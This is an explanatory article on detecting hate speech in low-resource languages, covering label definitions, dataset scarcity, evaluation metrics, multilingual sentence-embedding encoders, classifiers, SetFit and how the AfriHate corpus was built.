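# Hate speech detection in low-resource languages: why performance varies and what sentence-embedding classifiers achieve

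## What hate speech detectors decide, and what makes a language low-resource

Hate speech detection uses software to decide whether a post, comment or message attacks people because of a group they belong to. Social media companies use detectors to remove such posts or queue them for human moderators, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate circulates. Most detectors are text classifiers. People label thousands of posts as hateful or not, and a program learns from these examples how to label new ones. English has far more labelled posts than any other language. For the great majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, nobody has published any. Where labelled posts exist, the detectors trained on them vary widely in quality between languages.

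Hate speech detectors can do harm both by missing hate speech and by silencing harmless speech. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Myanmar, where a United Nations fact-finding mission found that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The mission also found that Facebook had contributed to a campaign of ethnic cleansing that drove more than 700,000 people from their homes. Burmese, the country's main language, has some 44 million speakers but very little data for building a detector. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) reports that observers in many parts of the Global South have documented both an absence of moderation and censorship by keyword, without regard to context. Keywords can fail because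 the same word can be harmless in one region and offensive in another. While collecting Hausa posts, the AfriHate team came across *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech attacks people, or incites others against them, because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. A mild example is "People from the hill villages are all thieves, send them back". Offensive language consists of insults, threats or profanity that do not attack anyone for belonging to a group, as in "You're an idiot and your recipe is rubbish". Toxicity is a broader label that covers both of these examples and often plain swearing, such as "This bloody bus is late again".

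Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew a similar line in *HATEDAY*, for which annotators sorted 240,000 tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their list of group characteristics includes politics, so "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful in their German sample. Muhammad and colleagues also include politics, and it dominates some of their data. Hateful posts in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, have 2,251 political target labels and 573 ethnic ones. In LtHate, a Lithuanian corpus built by Vaičiukynas and colleagues, 2,516 of the 6,477 hateful comments target political views. Many of these posts would count as offensive rather than hateful under a definition that protects only characteristics such as race and religion.

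No standard definition settles such cases. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 give no definition, 71 borrow one from earlier work, and 41 state their own. The label schemes also differ, with 34 datasets using a yes-or-no label, 24 using several mutually exclusive classes, and 54 arranging their labels in a hierarchy, typically with a yes-or-no question at the top.

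Researchers who train or test across several datasets must therefore map the labels onto a common scheme, and they have made opposite choices. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of detection across languages, keeps only the hate labels and treats insults and other abuse as non-hate. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges the offensive class of three datasets into hate, with the caveat that broad positive classes may inflate recall. Papers also differ on what the positive label means in what appears to be the same English collection (360,494 posts in one paper, 360,493 in another). *When Does Hate Transfer?* uses the label as hate, while Vaičiukynas and colleagues describe it as marking hateful or offensive content.

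These choices change the task a great deal. In the Portuguese tweets of Tonneau and colleagues, offensive posts outnumber hateful ones 19 to 1, so a merged positive class would be 95 percent insults, threats and swearing. A detector could do very well on it while barely recognising hate. A detector trained on merged labels and tested on hate alone will flag insults, as it was trained to do, and each one will be scored as an error. Comparisons between languages need the same caution. Vaičiukynas and colleagues tested detectors on hate speech in Lithuanian, toxicity in Russian and the mixed English collection, so a difference between their Russian and Lithuanian scores is partly a difference between two tasks.

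### From post to decision

A detector processes a post in four steps. The tokeniser splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, breaking an unfamiliar word into several fragments. The encoder, a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text (its pretraining), turns the pieces into vectors of numbers. Many encoders can also produce a single fixed-length vector for the whole post, called the sentence embedding. A classifier turns this vector into a score, usually between 0 and 1, which should be higher for hateful posts. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.5, a post that scores 0.62 is labelled "hateful" and one that scores 0.41 is not. Vaičiukynas and colleagues consider 0.5 a poor default and set their threshold so that the share of hateful posts the detector catches equals the share of neutral posts it clears. A platform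 more worried about wrongful removals would set it higher.

### Two kinds of scarcity

Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (Tan and Duan, 2026) cites a survey of 150 papers whose definitions drew on political conditions, people and infrastructure, datasets and tools, and the agency of the language community. A detector depends most directly on two kinds of text. Pretraining uses billions of words of unlabelled text, which affects how well the tokeniser and encoder handle the language. The classifier is then trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled posts. A language can be short of either or both. More unlabelled text can be gathered by crawling and digitising, but more labels require native speakers willing to read abuse for hours.

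The table below compares six languages. The speaker and research dataset counts come from Tan and Duan, except for the Lithuanian speaker count, which is a round number. The amounts of web text come from *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection for training language models, and the last column comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Research datasets, any task | Web text (billion words) | Hate speech datasets in the survey |
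|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 252.4 | 196 | 60.3 | 3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 120.7 | 16 | outside the 80 largest | 1, mixed with Yoruba and English |
| Yoruba | 49.9 | 10 | outside the 80 largest | 1, mixed with Pidgin and English |
| Burmese | 44.4 | 9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Tigrinya | 10.7 | 2 | outside the 80 largest | 0 |
| Lithuanian | about 3 | not counted | 9.1 | 0 |

Vaičiukynas and colleagues call Lithuanian a prototypical low-resource language, which is fair for labelled data. They cite one earlier study, with 27,358 annotated comments, and their own corpus adds 12,054. The description fits pretraining text much less well, since *FineWeb2* contains more than ten times as many words of Lithuanian as of Burmese. A good result in Lithuanian is therefore weak evidence about languages that rarely appear in encoders' pretraining data.

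Tigrinya is nearly the reverse case. Muhammad and colleagues supply 2,940 hateful posts in it, the second most among their fifteen African languages after Swahili, but the language has little text for pretraining. It is not among the 80 largest languages in *FineWeb2*, the smallest of which is Central Kurdish, with 0.24 billion words.

Yoruba is short of both. AfriHate contains 4,879 labelled Yoruba posts, of which 2,655 are abusive, 2,074 neutral and only 150 hateful. AfriHate reports at least 100 posts of each class in every test set, which would leave at most 50 hateful Yoruba posts for training and tuning. If abuse and hate were merged, Yoruba would have 2,805 positive examples, so whether it counts as low-resource depends partly on how the labels are defined. Nigerian Pidgin has more hateful posts, 1,177 out of 10,599, but that is still not many for a language of 120 million people.

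Indonesian has a quarter of a billion speakers and 60 billion words of web text, so the encoder should have had plenty to learn from. But there is little Indonesian material for hate speech detection specifically. Wang and colleagues found three Indonesian datasets, compared with eight for Italian. HateCheck, the suite of functional tests that Tonneau and colleagues used to probe detectors for known weaknesses, did not cover Indonesian.

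Datasets are spread very unevenly across languages. The 135 datasets in the survey cover 36 languages, but 55 of the datasets are in English alone. Italian and German follow with eight each, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese with five each, and Croatian with four. Twelve languages or varieties, among them Bengali, Hausa and Ukrainian, have a single dataset each. English also appears in all nine datasets whose posts switch between languages, so 64 of the 135 include English. Wang and colleagues also counted datasets of offensive language and cyberbullying, so fewer than 135 cover hate speech in the narrow sense.

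However, the survey misses some work, including AfriHate and LtHate. Its searches ended in February 2025. Muhammad and colleagues cite four earlier papers with Nigerian Pidgin data, but the survey includes only one of them. Tan and Duan found the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 200 most widely spoken languages, 118 have no dataset of any kind in the two big catalogues they checked. Yet when they traced citations in research papers for the 141 least catalogued languages, they found 609 datasets covering 53 of those languages. Only 356 of the datasets still had a working public link. Some of the apparent scarcity is therefore due to poor record-keeping, though developers can't use a dataset if its link is dead.

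Counts by language also miss posts that do not belong to a single language. Speakers in multilingual societies routinely mix two languages in a sentence or write one language in the script of another, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that neither language's resources cover such posts.

### How to read the scores

Researchers summarise a detector's quality in several numbers, and these can disagree sharply about the same detector. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which human labellers marked 100 as hateful. The share of hateful posts, here 10 percent, is the prevalence. A detector flags 120 posts and is right about half of them:

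| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hateful (100) | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Labelled not hateful (900) | 60 false positives (FP) | 840 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The last column of the next table gives the expected score of a classifier that guesses at random.

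| Measure | Formula | Value here | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | up to 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 120 = 0.50 | the prevalence, 0.10 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | the share of posts it flags |
| F1, hateful class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120 / 220 = 0.545 | 0.10 if it flags a tenth of posts, 0.17 if it flags half |
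| F1, other class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 1,680 / 1,780 = 0.944 | 0.90 if it flags a tenth of posts, 0.64 if it flags half |
| Macro F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.745 | at most 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.49 | 0 |
| AUC ROC | P(hateful post scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ | 0.34 | about the prevalence, 0.10 |

Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), measures agreement corrected for chance, where pₒ is the accuracy and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The detector flags 12 percent of posts and the labellers marked 10 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. With an accuracy of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49, which is moderate on the usual scale. Kappa can also measure agreement between two human labellers.

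AUC ROC and average precision measure how well a classifier's scores rank posts, without requiring a threshold. AUC ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores above a randomly chosen non-hateful one, with ties counting half. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated by going down the ranking from the top score, multiplying the gain in recall at each step k, Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁, by the precision at that step, Pₖ, and adding up the products.

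A confusion matrix doesn't include individual scores, but one can still calculate AUC ROC and average precision from it by treating "flagged" and "passed" as the only two scores. Among all pairs of one hateful and one non-hateful post, the detector ranks the hateful post higher in 0.60 × 0.933 = 0.56 and ties in 0.413. Ties count as half, so AUC ROC is 0.56 + 0.207 = 0.77. For average precision, the flagged posts bring recall to 0.60 at a precision of 0.50, and the rest bring it to 1 at a precision of 0.10, which gives 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34. Both values would normally be higher if calculated from the individual scores.

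Accuracy is an unreliable measure because a program that never flags anything scores 0.90 on this test set, the same as the worked detector, even though the program's kappa is 0 and its macro F1 is only 0.47. Macro F1 can also mislead, because the score expected from random guessing depends on the number of classes. That score is at most one half with two classes and at most one third with three, as in AfriHate (hate, abusive and neutral). A macro F1 of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance in a two-class test but well above chance in a three-class one.

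Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are hateful. If half the posts in the test set were hateful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its recall and AUC ROC would not change, but its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.90. Many test sets are close to that balance, although hate is rare in ordinary traffic. The English test set in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, for example, has 502 hateful posts out of 1,038. Prevalence also sets the chance level for average precision. In the data of Vaičiukynas and colleagues, the positive class makes up 54 percent of the Lithuanian comments, 27 percent of the English and 19 percent of the Russian. An average precision of 0.60 would therefore be scarcely better than guessing in Lithuanian but about three times the chance level in Russian.

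## How a sentence-embedding classifier works

A sentence-embedding classifier is a small classifier that takes an encoder's sentence embeddings as input. Developers usually download a pretrained encoder and freeze it, so its weights do not change while they train the classifier, and only the classifier needs labelled posts. The encoder's earlier training, often on hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, should already have placed posts with similar meanings close together. If it also separated hateful posts from the rest, a few labelled examples are enough to find the boundary.

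### From tokens to one vector

Once the tokeniser has split a post into word pieces, or tokens, the encoder looks up a starting vector for each one and revises it layer by layer. Nearly all current encoders are transformers, in which each layer recalculates every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text. A token's final vector therefore depends on the words around it, so "vermin" gets a different vector in "The barn is full of vermin" than in "Those people are vermin".

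A post of n tokens leaves the encoder as n vectors, h₁ to hₙ, but most classifiers need an input of fixed length. Pooling combines the vectors into one. The commonest method, mean pooling, takes their average:

e = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Suppose that a post has three tokens and that each vector has three numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). If the token vectors are (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6), averaging them gives the sentence embedding e, which is (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Max pooling takes the largest value in each position, which gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.6). Other models use only the final vector of a special token that the tokeniser adds at the start of every text. That vector draws on all the other tokens, so training can turn it into a summary of the post.

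The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Pooling alone does not produce good sentence embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested this with BERT, an English encoder pretrained to fill in missing words, by comparing the cosine similarities of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The average rank correlation was 0.55 for mean pooling of BERT's output, 0.29 for the start token, and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors, an older technique with one fixed vector per word. Training BERT further on labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75. Multilingual encoders have the same weakness, so developers of embedding models add a stage of training on whole sentences.

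### What training brings close together

Translation is one source of such training. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) used it to build LASER, which covers 93 languages and is described in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*. LASER pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that writes a sentence token by token. The encoder, a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer), reduces a sentence to a vector of 1,024 numbers by max pooling. The decoder must then produce the English or Spanish translation from this vector alone. The encoder receives no label for the input language. If a Turkish sentence and a Swahili one both mean "The market opens at dawn", a simple way for the encoder to help the decoder produce the same translation is to give them nearly the same vector. After training both networks on 223 million pairs of translated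 sentences, the developers discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

However, nothing in this set-up forces translations together. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, point out that a powerful decoder can learn to produce the same translation from two distant vectors. Their own model, also named SONAR, starts from a translation system for 200 languages, squeezes the encoder's output into one vector by mean pooling, and combines three losses:

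L = L(translation) + 0.1 × L(distance) + 0.01 × L(denoising)

The distance loss is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation. With this loss alone, the encoder could give every sentence the same vector, which would be useless. The translation loss prevents this because the decoder could not produce different sentences from identical vectors. The denoising loss requires the decoder to restore a sentence from a damaged copy, which encourages the encoder to keep details.

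In one experiment, the team gave copying the input the same weight as translation during training. The decoder then reproduced sentences almost word for word, but the embeddings of translations moved further apart. The share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was not their own translation rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent.

SONAR also handles speech in 37 languages. Its developers trained speech encoders to give each recording the same vector as its written transcript. *FLiP* (2026), a study of what sentence embeddings contain, describes the result as a shared 1,024-dimensional space in which speech and text with the same meaning align. A classifier trained on written posts could therefore, in principle, score voice messages too. Developers can add a written language to an existing model in a similar way. They embed English sentences with the existing encoder, then train a new encoder to give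 translations of those sentences the same vectors. LASER3 extended LASER to low-resource languages this way.

*Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LaBSE, a model that drops the decoder and learns by ranking translations. Each training step takes a batch of 4,096 translation pairs and scores every sentence against all 4,096 candidate translations. The loss is low if the true translation scores well above the other 4,095. To widen this gap, the team subtracts a margin of 0.3 from the true pair's score during training, so the loss is still sizeable when the true translation scores only slightly above the others. LaBSE learned from 6 billion translation pairs in 109 languages. Its sentence embedding is the start token's vector, scaled to length 1.

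Training of this kind, which contrasts a right answer with wrong ones, is contrastive learning. Multilingual E5 and BGE-M3, two widely used embedding models, both use a contrastive loss named InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p*) / τ) / Σₚ exp(s(q, p) / τ) ]

Here q is a text, p* is its true partner, and the sum runs over p* and all the wrong candidates. The score s is the cosine similarity, and the constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, set τ to 0.01 for the original English E5. Suppose the true partner has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with q, and two wrong candidates have 0.78 and 0.70. Dividing by 0.01 gives 80, 78 and 70. The fraction in brackets is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, nearly all of it due to the candidate at 0.78.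 Training therefore concentrates on the wrong candidates that are hardest to tell from the true partner.

The wrong candidates need no labelling, since they are simply the partners of the other texts in the batch. The right ones come from pairs that already exist on the web, and their nature determines what the model treats as similar. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, list about a billion pairs:

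| Kind of pair | Source | Pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Title and the text below it | Wikipedia, web pages, news | 470 |
| Comment and reply | Reddit | 160 |
| Sentence and translation | NLLB translation data | 160 |
| Prompt and response | xP3 instruction data | 80 |
| Question and answer | Stack Exchange | 50 |
| Title and abstract, or two papers linked by a citation | Scientific papers | 50 |
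| Other | Various | 10 |

Only about a sixth of these pairs are translations. Nearly half match a title with its text, which share a subject but seldom have the same meaning. A second, much smaller stage uses 1.6 million pairs, mostly questions matched with passages that answer them.

In *M3-Embedding*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to train BGE-M3 on 1.2 billion pairs in 194 languages. They designed it for search, so it can also produce a weight for each word and a vector for each token, but an embedding classifier uses only its single vector for the whole text, which comes from the start token. Both BGE-M3 and the large version of multilingual E5 build on XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages. Some newer models build on large language models instead. *FLiP* describes one of these, Google's Gemini Embeddings, which uses mean pooling to produce up to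 3,072 numbers per text.

### Static models

Running an encoder with half a billion parameters on every post is slow without specialised chips. Model2Vec, a method from the software developer Minish, replaces the encoder with a lookup table. According to Minish, the full encoder processes each token in the vocabulary once, by itself, and the table stores the resulting vectors in compressed form. Embedding a post then only requires looking up its tokens' vectors and averaging them. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a static model for Russian, explains that such models often give very frequent tokens less weight because they add little to a sentence's specific meaning.

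Further training can bring the table's averaged vectors closer to the full encoder's sentence embeddings. Minish (2025) describes a procedure, Tokenlearn, that adjusts the table to reduce the mean squared error between the two. According to Minish's *potion-multilingual-128M Model Card*, the multilingual model potion was trained this way, with BGE-M3 as the full encoder. It has 128 million parameters and produces 256 numbers per post, so its table can hold about 500,000 tokens.

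Minish's *Model2Vec Introduction blogpost* (2024) concedes that a token keeps the same vector in every context, but argues that the surrounding words usually make the meaning clear enough. This is doubtful for hate speech, because averaging fixed vectors also discards word order. "They are vermin, we are not" and "We are vermin, they are not" contain the same words, so they get the same embedding, apart from the effect of capital letters. No classifier using these embeddings can tell the two sentences apart, however many labelled examples it is trained on, whereas a full encoder can give them different vectors.

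### Classifiers that use the embedding

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in common use. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and converts the sum z into a probability p:

z = w · e + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose the embedding from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), belongs to a post that attacks a group with a slur. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, z = 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and p = 0.67. Another user quotes the slur to condemn it. The second post has a similar subject and wording, so its embedding might be (0.55, 0.25, 0.4), which gives z = 0.55 and p = 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both posts.

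Labelling the second post as harmless and training on it does not easily solve the problem. Training reduces the log loss, which is −log(p) for a hateful post and −log(1 − p) for any other. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η(p − y)e and the bias by −η(p − y), where y is the label (1 or 0) and η is the step size. With η = 1, one step on the quoting post lowers its score from 0.63 to 0.40. It also lowers the attack's score from 0.67 to 0.43, so the classifier now misses the attack. Because the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.996, almost any change that lowers one score also lowers the other.

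Weights of (44, −44, 0) and a bias of −15.4 would separate the two posts, giving the attack a score of 0.90 and the quotation 0.10. But weights this large would make scores change sharply with tiny differences between embeddings, so developers normally add a penalty on large weights. They would need many pairs of attacks and quotations to show that such a small difference between embeddings is reliable.

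*Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Aluru, Mathew and colleagues, 2020) combined LASER embeddings with logistic regression in nine languages. More flexible classifiers can account for how the numbers in an embedding interact, for example when a high value in one position signals hate only if another value is low. A small feed-forward network does this by passing the embedding through one or more hidden layers. Artetxe and Schwenk used two such layers, of 512 and 384 units, on fixed LASER embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

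Gradient-boosted trees are another flexible option. A decision tree puts the embedding through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 17th number exceeds 0.03, and the outcome determines how much the tree adds to z. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each to reduce the errors that remain:

Fₘ(e) = Fₘ₋₁(e) + η tₘ(e)

Here tₘ is the newest tree, Fₘ is the total after m trees, and η again sets the step size. Vaičiukynas and colleagues used CatBoost, a program of this type, with up to 500 trees, eight levels of tests per tree and η = 0.05. They held back a fifth of the training posts and stopped adding trees once 30 more trees had not improved AUC ROC on those posts. They also weighted the positive class by the ratio of negative to positive examples, so in their Russian data, where 19 percent of comments are toxic, each toxic comment counted about 4.2 times as much as a neutral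 one.

These classifiers all need both hateful and harmless examples. The Lithuanian team also tested a detector trained on hateful examples alone, the histogram-based outlier score (HBOS). For each position in the embedding, HBOS builds a histogram of the values found in hateful posts. A new post's score depends on how common its values are:

HBOS(e) = Σⱼ log(1 / dⱼ(eⱼ))

Here dⱼ(eⱼ) is the height of the bar that contains the post's jth number. For example, if a post's embedding has two numbers, and they fall in bars with heights of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. A second post whose numbers fall in bars with heights of 0.05 and 0.1 scores 5.30, so it is much less like the known hate speech.

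HBOS is fast and doesn't require developers to collect harmless examples, but it ignores how the numbers vary together. More seriously, it has no information about what harmless posts look like. If most of the training examples attack migrants, the histograms will largely describe posts about migrants, and a neutral comment on migration may fit them just as well. CatBoost did better in every comparison the team ran.

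The next table shows how much each classifier has to learn from a 1,024-number embedding. The feed-forward row assumes Artetxe and Schwenk's two layers and a single output, and the CatBoost row uses the settings above.

| Classifier | Labelled posts needed | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hateful and harmless | 1,024 weights and 1 bias |
| Feed-forward network | Hateful and harmless | 722,177 weights and biases |
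| CatBoost | Hateful and harmless | Up to 500 trees, each with up to 256 outcomes |
| HBOS | Hateful only | 1,024 histograms |

### Shortening the vector

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses embeddings before the classifier uses them. It subtracts the average embedding μ and finds the direction in which the training posts vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the columns of a matrix V hold the first 64 directions, the shortened embedding is

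e′ = Vᵀ(e − μ)

Vaičiukynas and colleagues shortened all their embeddings to 64 numbers in this way. At four bytes per number, this reduces the storage for a million 1,024-number embeddings from 4.1 gigabytes to 256 megabytes. They calculated μ and V from the training posts only, because including test posts would have leaked information from them into the detector.

PCA does not use labels when choosing which directions to keep. The team argues that directions with little variation often contain noise, and CatBoost performed almost as well after the compression. But a small, consistent difference between attacks and quotations of attacks could lie in one of the deleted directions, and no classifier could then recover it from the remaining 64 numbers.

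Some encoders make PCA unnecessary. In Matryoshka representation learning, developers train the encoder so that the first part of each vector works as an embedding by itself. Users of jina-embeddings-v3, for example, can keep only the first 32, 64 or 128 of the 1,024 numbers in each vector.

### Why a few labels can be enough

Logistic regression on 1,024 dimensions has 1,025 trainable parameters. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, continues training the encoder on labelled posts. The large multilingual E5 has 560 million parameters and BGE-M3 has 569 million, so fine-tuning either one adjusts more than 500,000 times as many parameters as logistic regression does. LaBSE is smaller, with 471 million parameters according to *Multilingual Sentence Transformer as A Multilingual Word Aligner* (2023). When only a few hundred labelled posts are available, a model with so many trainable parameters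 can memorise coincidences in the sample, such as the name of a politician who appears in several hateful posts.

The contrast is smaller than the difference in parameter counts, though, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little. Much of a multilingual encoder is also a table of starting vectors, one per token, and posts in one language use few of its rows. LaBSE's table holds 768 numbers for each of 501,153 tokens, or 385 million of the model's 471 million parameters.

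A classifier with only 1,025 parameters can still memorise its training data. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 posts perfectly, even if their labels are random. How well the classifier handles new posts depends more on how the embeddings are arranged than on the number of parameters. If the encoder has placed similar posts close together, small weights are enough to separate the classes, and a boundary that fits the labelled posts will probably fit their unlabelled neighbours too. If hateful and harmless posts are mixed together, a perfect fit to 100 labels is little evidence that the classifier will label new posts correctly.

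Freezing the encoder also saves computation and storage. Developers can embed each post once and reuse the vector for any number of classifiers. Each new task then requires only its own small classifier, as Wang and colleagues note in their paper on the English E5. A logistic regression classifier takes up about 4 kilobytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for a fine-tuned copy of a 560-million-parameter encoder.

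### Hate and talk about hate

Because the encoder is frozen, the classifier must work with distinctions that the encoder learned for other purposes. Training an encoder to match texts by meaning or topic does little to separate an attack from a discussion of that attack, and the training data could even push the two together. The pairs that Wang and colleagues used for multilingual E5 include 160 million Reddit comments with their replies. When one user posts an insult about a religious group and another answers "Calling them that is disgusting", contrastive training treats the two as a matching pair and increases their similarity, although a hate speech detector needs to tell them apart. How often this happens is unknown.

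Translation pairs are safer in this respect, since a faithful translation of a condemnation is still a condemnation. But the wrong candidates in a batch are mostly about other subjects, so the encoder can usually find the true translation by subject alone. For example, it can match a sentence about a mosque to its translation among thousands of sentences about football, recipes and tax. It needs finer distinctions only if the batch contains similar sentences with different meanings.

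Duquenne and colleagues tested how well embedding models distinguish a correct translation from a nearly identical wrong one. They used each model to find the English translations of sentences in 200 languages, first among ordinary sentences and then with altered copies added that changed a name, a number or the direction of cause and effect. LaBSE's error rate rose from 10.7 to 36.1 percent, and SONAR's from 1.4 to 15.2 percent. LaBSE covers only about half of these languages, which explains some of its errors in both tests but not the large increase. The test did not involve hate speech, but "They are vermin" and "He called them vermin" also differ by only a few words and share a topic.

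Reimers and Gurevych found a related problem with arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. They trained embeddings to reflect whether two arguments made the same claim for the same reason. When the training data included all three topics, the similarity between embeddings correlated with human ratings at 0.74. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the correlation fell to 0.51. Much of what the embeddings had learned was therefore specific to the training topics. A hate speech detector may likewise need new examples when people target a group that its training posts did not mention.

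General-purpose encoders learn some relevant distinctions. In the second stage of training the English E5, Wang and colleagues taught the model to move the embeddings of contradictory sentence pairs apart. The multilingual version is trained the same way, and 275,000 of its 1.6 million second-stage pairs come from data of this kind. Its instruction-tuned variant also accepts a description of the task along with the text, which could make the embedding reflect hostility more and subject matter less. But an instruction cannot make up for a distinction the encoder never learned, and the most reliable way to teach one is to train the encoder on examples of it.

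### Adapting the encoder with SetFit

SetFit trains the encoder on such examples while still needing only a few labels. Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, introduced it as a method with two stages. The first stage turns labelled posts into pairs and uses the pairs to adapt the encoder. A pair has a target of 1 if both posts have the same label and 0 if their labels differ. Training then reduces the squared difference between the pair's cosine similarity and its target:

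L = (cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) − t)²

Pairing posts produces more training examples from a small sample. K posts form K(K − 1)/2 different pairs, so eight hateful and eight harmless posts yield 120 pairs, of which 56 have matching labels and 64 do not. By default, SetFit draws 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs for each class, or 80 in all for a two-class task. The team went through the pairs once in batches of 16, so they updated the encoder only five times.

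In the second stage, the adapted encoder embeds the original 16 posts again, and a logistic regression classifier learns from these embeddings and the posts' labels. The encoder can then embed a new post, and the classifier converts that embedding into a probability.

In the worked example, the attack and the quotation have different labels, so the target for their pair is 0, but their cosine similarity is 0.996. The loss is 0.99, almost the maximum for such a pair. To reduce it, the first stage changes how the encoder represents the two posts, whereas logistic regression on frozen embeddings could only place a boundary in the narrow gap between them.

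SetFit loses some advantages of a frozen encoder. Each task needs its own copy of the encoder, and developers must re-embed all stored posts after adapting it. Some pairs can also train the encoder to treat unrelated posts as similar. For example, a complaint about a bus and a recipe have a target similarity of 1 because both are labelled harmless. The method can only teach distinctions that are present in the sample. If none of the eight harmless posts quotes a slur, no pair trains the encoder to separate quotation from attack.

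## How labelled data is made, and why scores differ between datasets

A detector's test score measures only how well it handles the kinds of post in its test set. Researchers usually draw the training and test posts from one collection, so the way they choose posts affects both what a detector learns and how good it appears to be. For example, Muhammad and colleagues used one set of labels for all 15 African languages in AfriHate, but the way they found posts had to vary between languages.

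### Building AfriHate

The team collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 through Twitter's interface for researchers, which could filter by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya. For the other languages, they searched using keywords, hashtags, common function words, locations and user accounts. Their lists of hateful keywords ranged from 20 terms for Twi and 23 for Nigerian Pidgin to 264 for Kinyarwanda. Some terms came from native speakers, some from published lexicons, and some from an anonymous form that followers of social media influencers filled in. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers gathered all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post hateful content. For Pidgin and Swahili, the team also relabelled posts from older datasets.

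Searching by keyword and place returns tweets in several languages, and existing language identification software often misidentifies African languages, partly because users switch between languages and scripts. The team therefore trained their own identifier on social media text and asked annotators to flag any tweet in the wrong language.

A pilot round of labelling found few hateful tweets in some languages, even though the searches had targeted hateful and abusive words. Most of the Hausa tweets were neutral, partly because of keywords such as *aboki*, the Hausa word for "friend", which can be an insult in southern Nigeria. Hausa is mainly a northern language, so a search for *aboki* in Hausa tweets will mostly find people talking about their friends. Southerners who use it as an insult may well be writing in Pidgin, Igbo or Yoruba, and their tweets would belong in a different dataset.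 A classifier trained on the Hausa tweets would therefore learn that the word is harmless, and could miss some insults in tweets from the south.

To find more hateful posts, the team added a round of pre-selection in eight languages: Moroccan Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Pidgin, Twi, Xhosa and Zulu. Annotators looked through a separate pool of tweets and picked out those likely to be hateful or abusive. Three annotators then labelled each of these tweets, and the original pick counted as a fourth vote.

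Crowdsourcing sites have few speakers of these languages, so the team trained three to eleven native speakers per language under a native-speaking lead. The annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and a majority vote decided the final label. This produced 90,437 labelled tweets.

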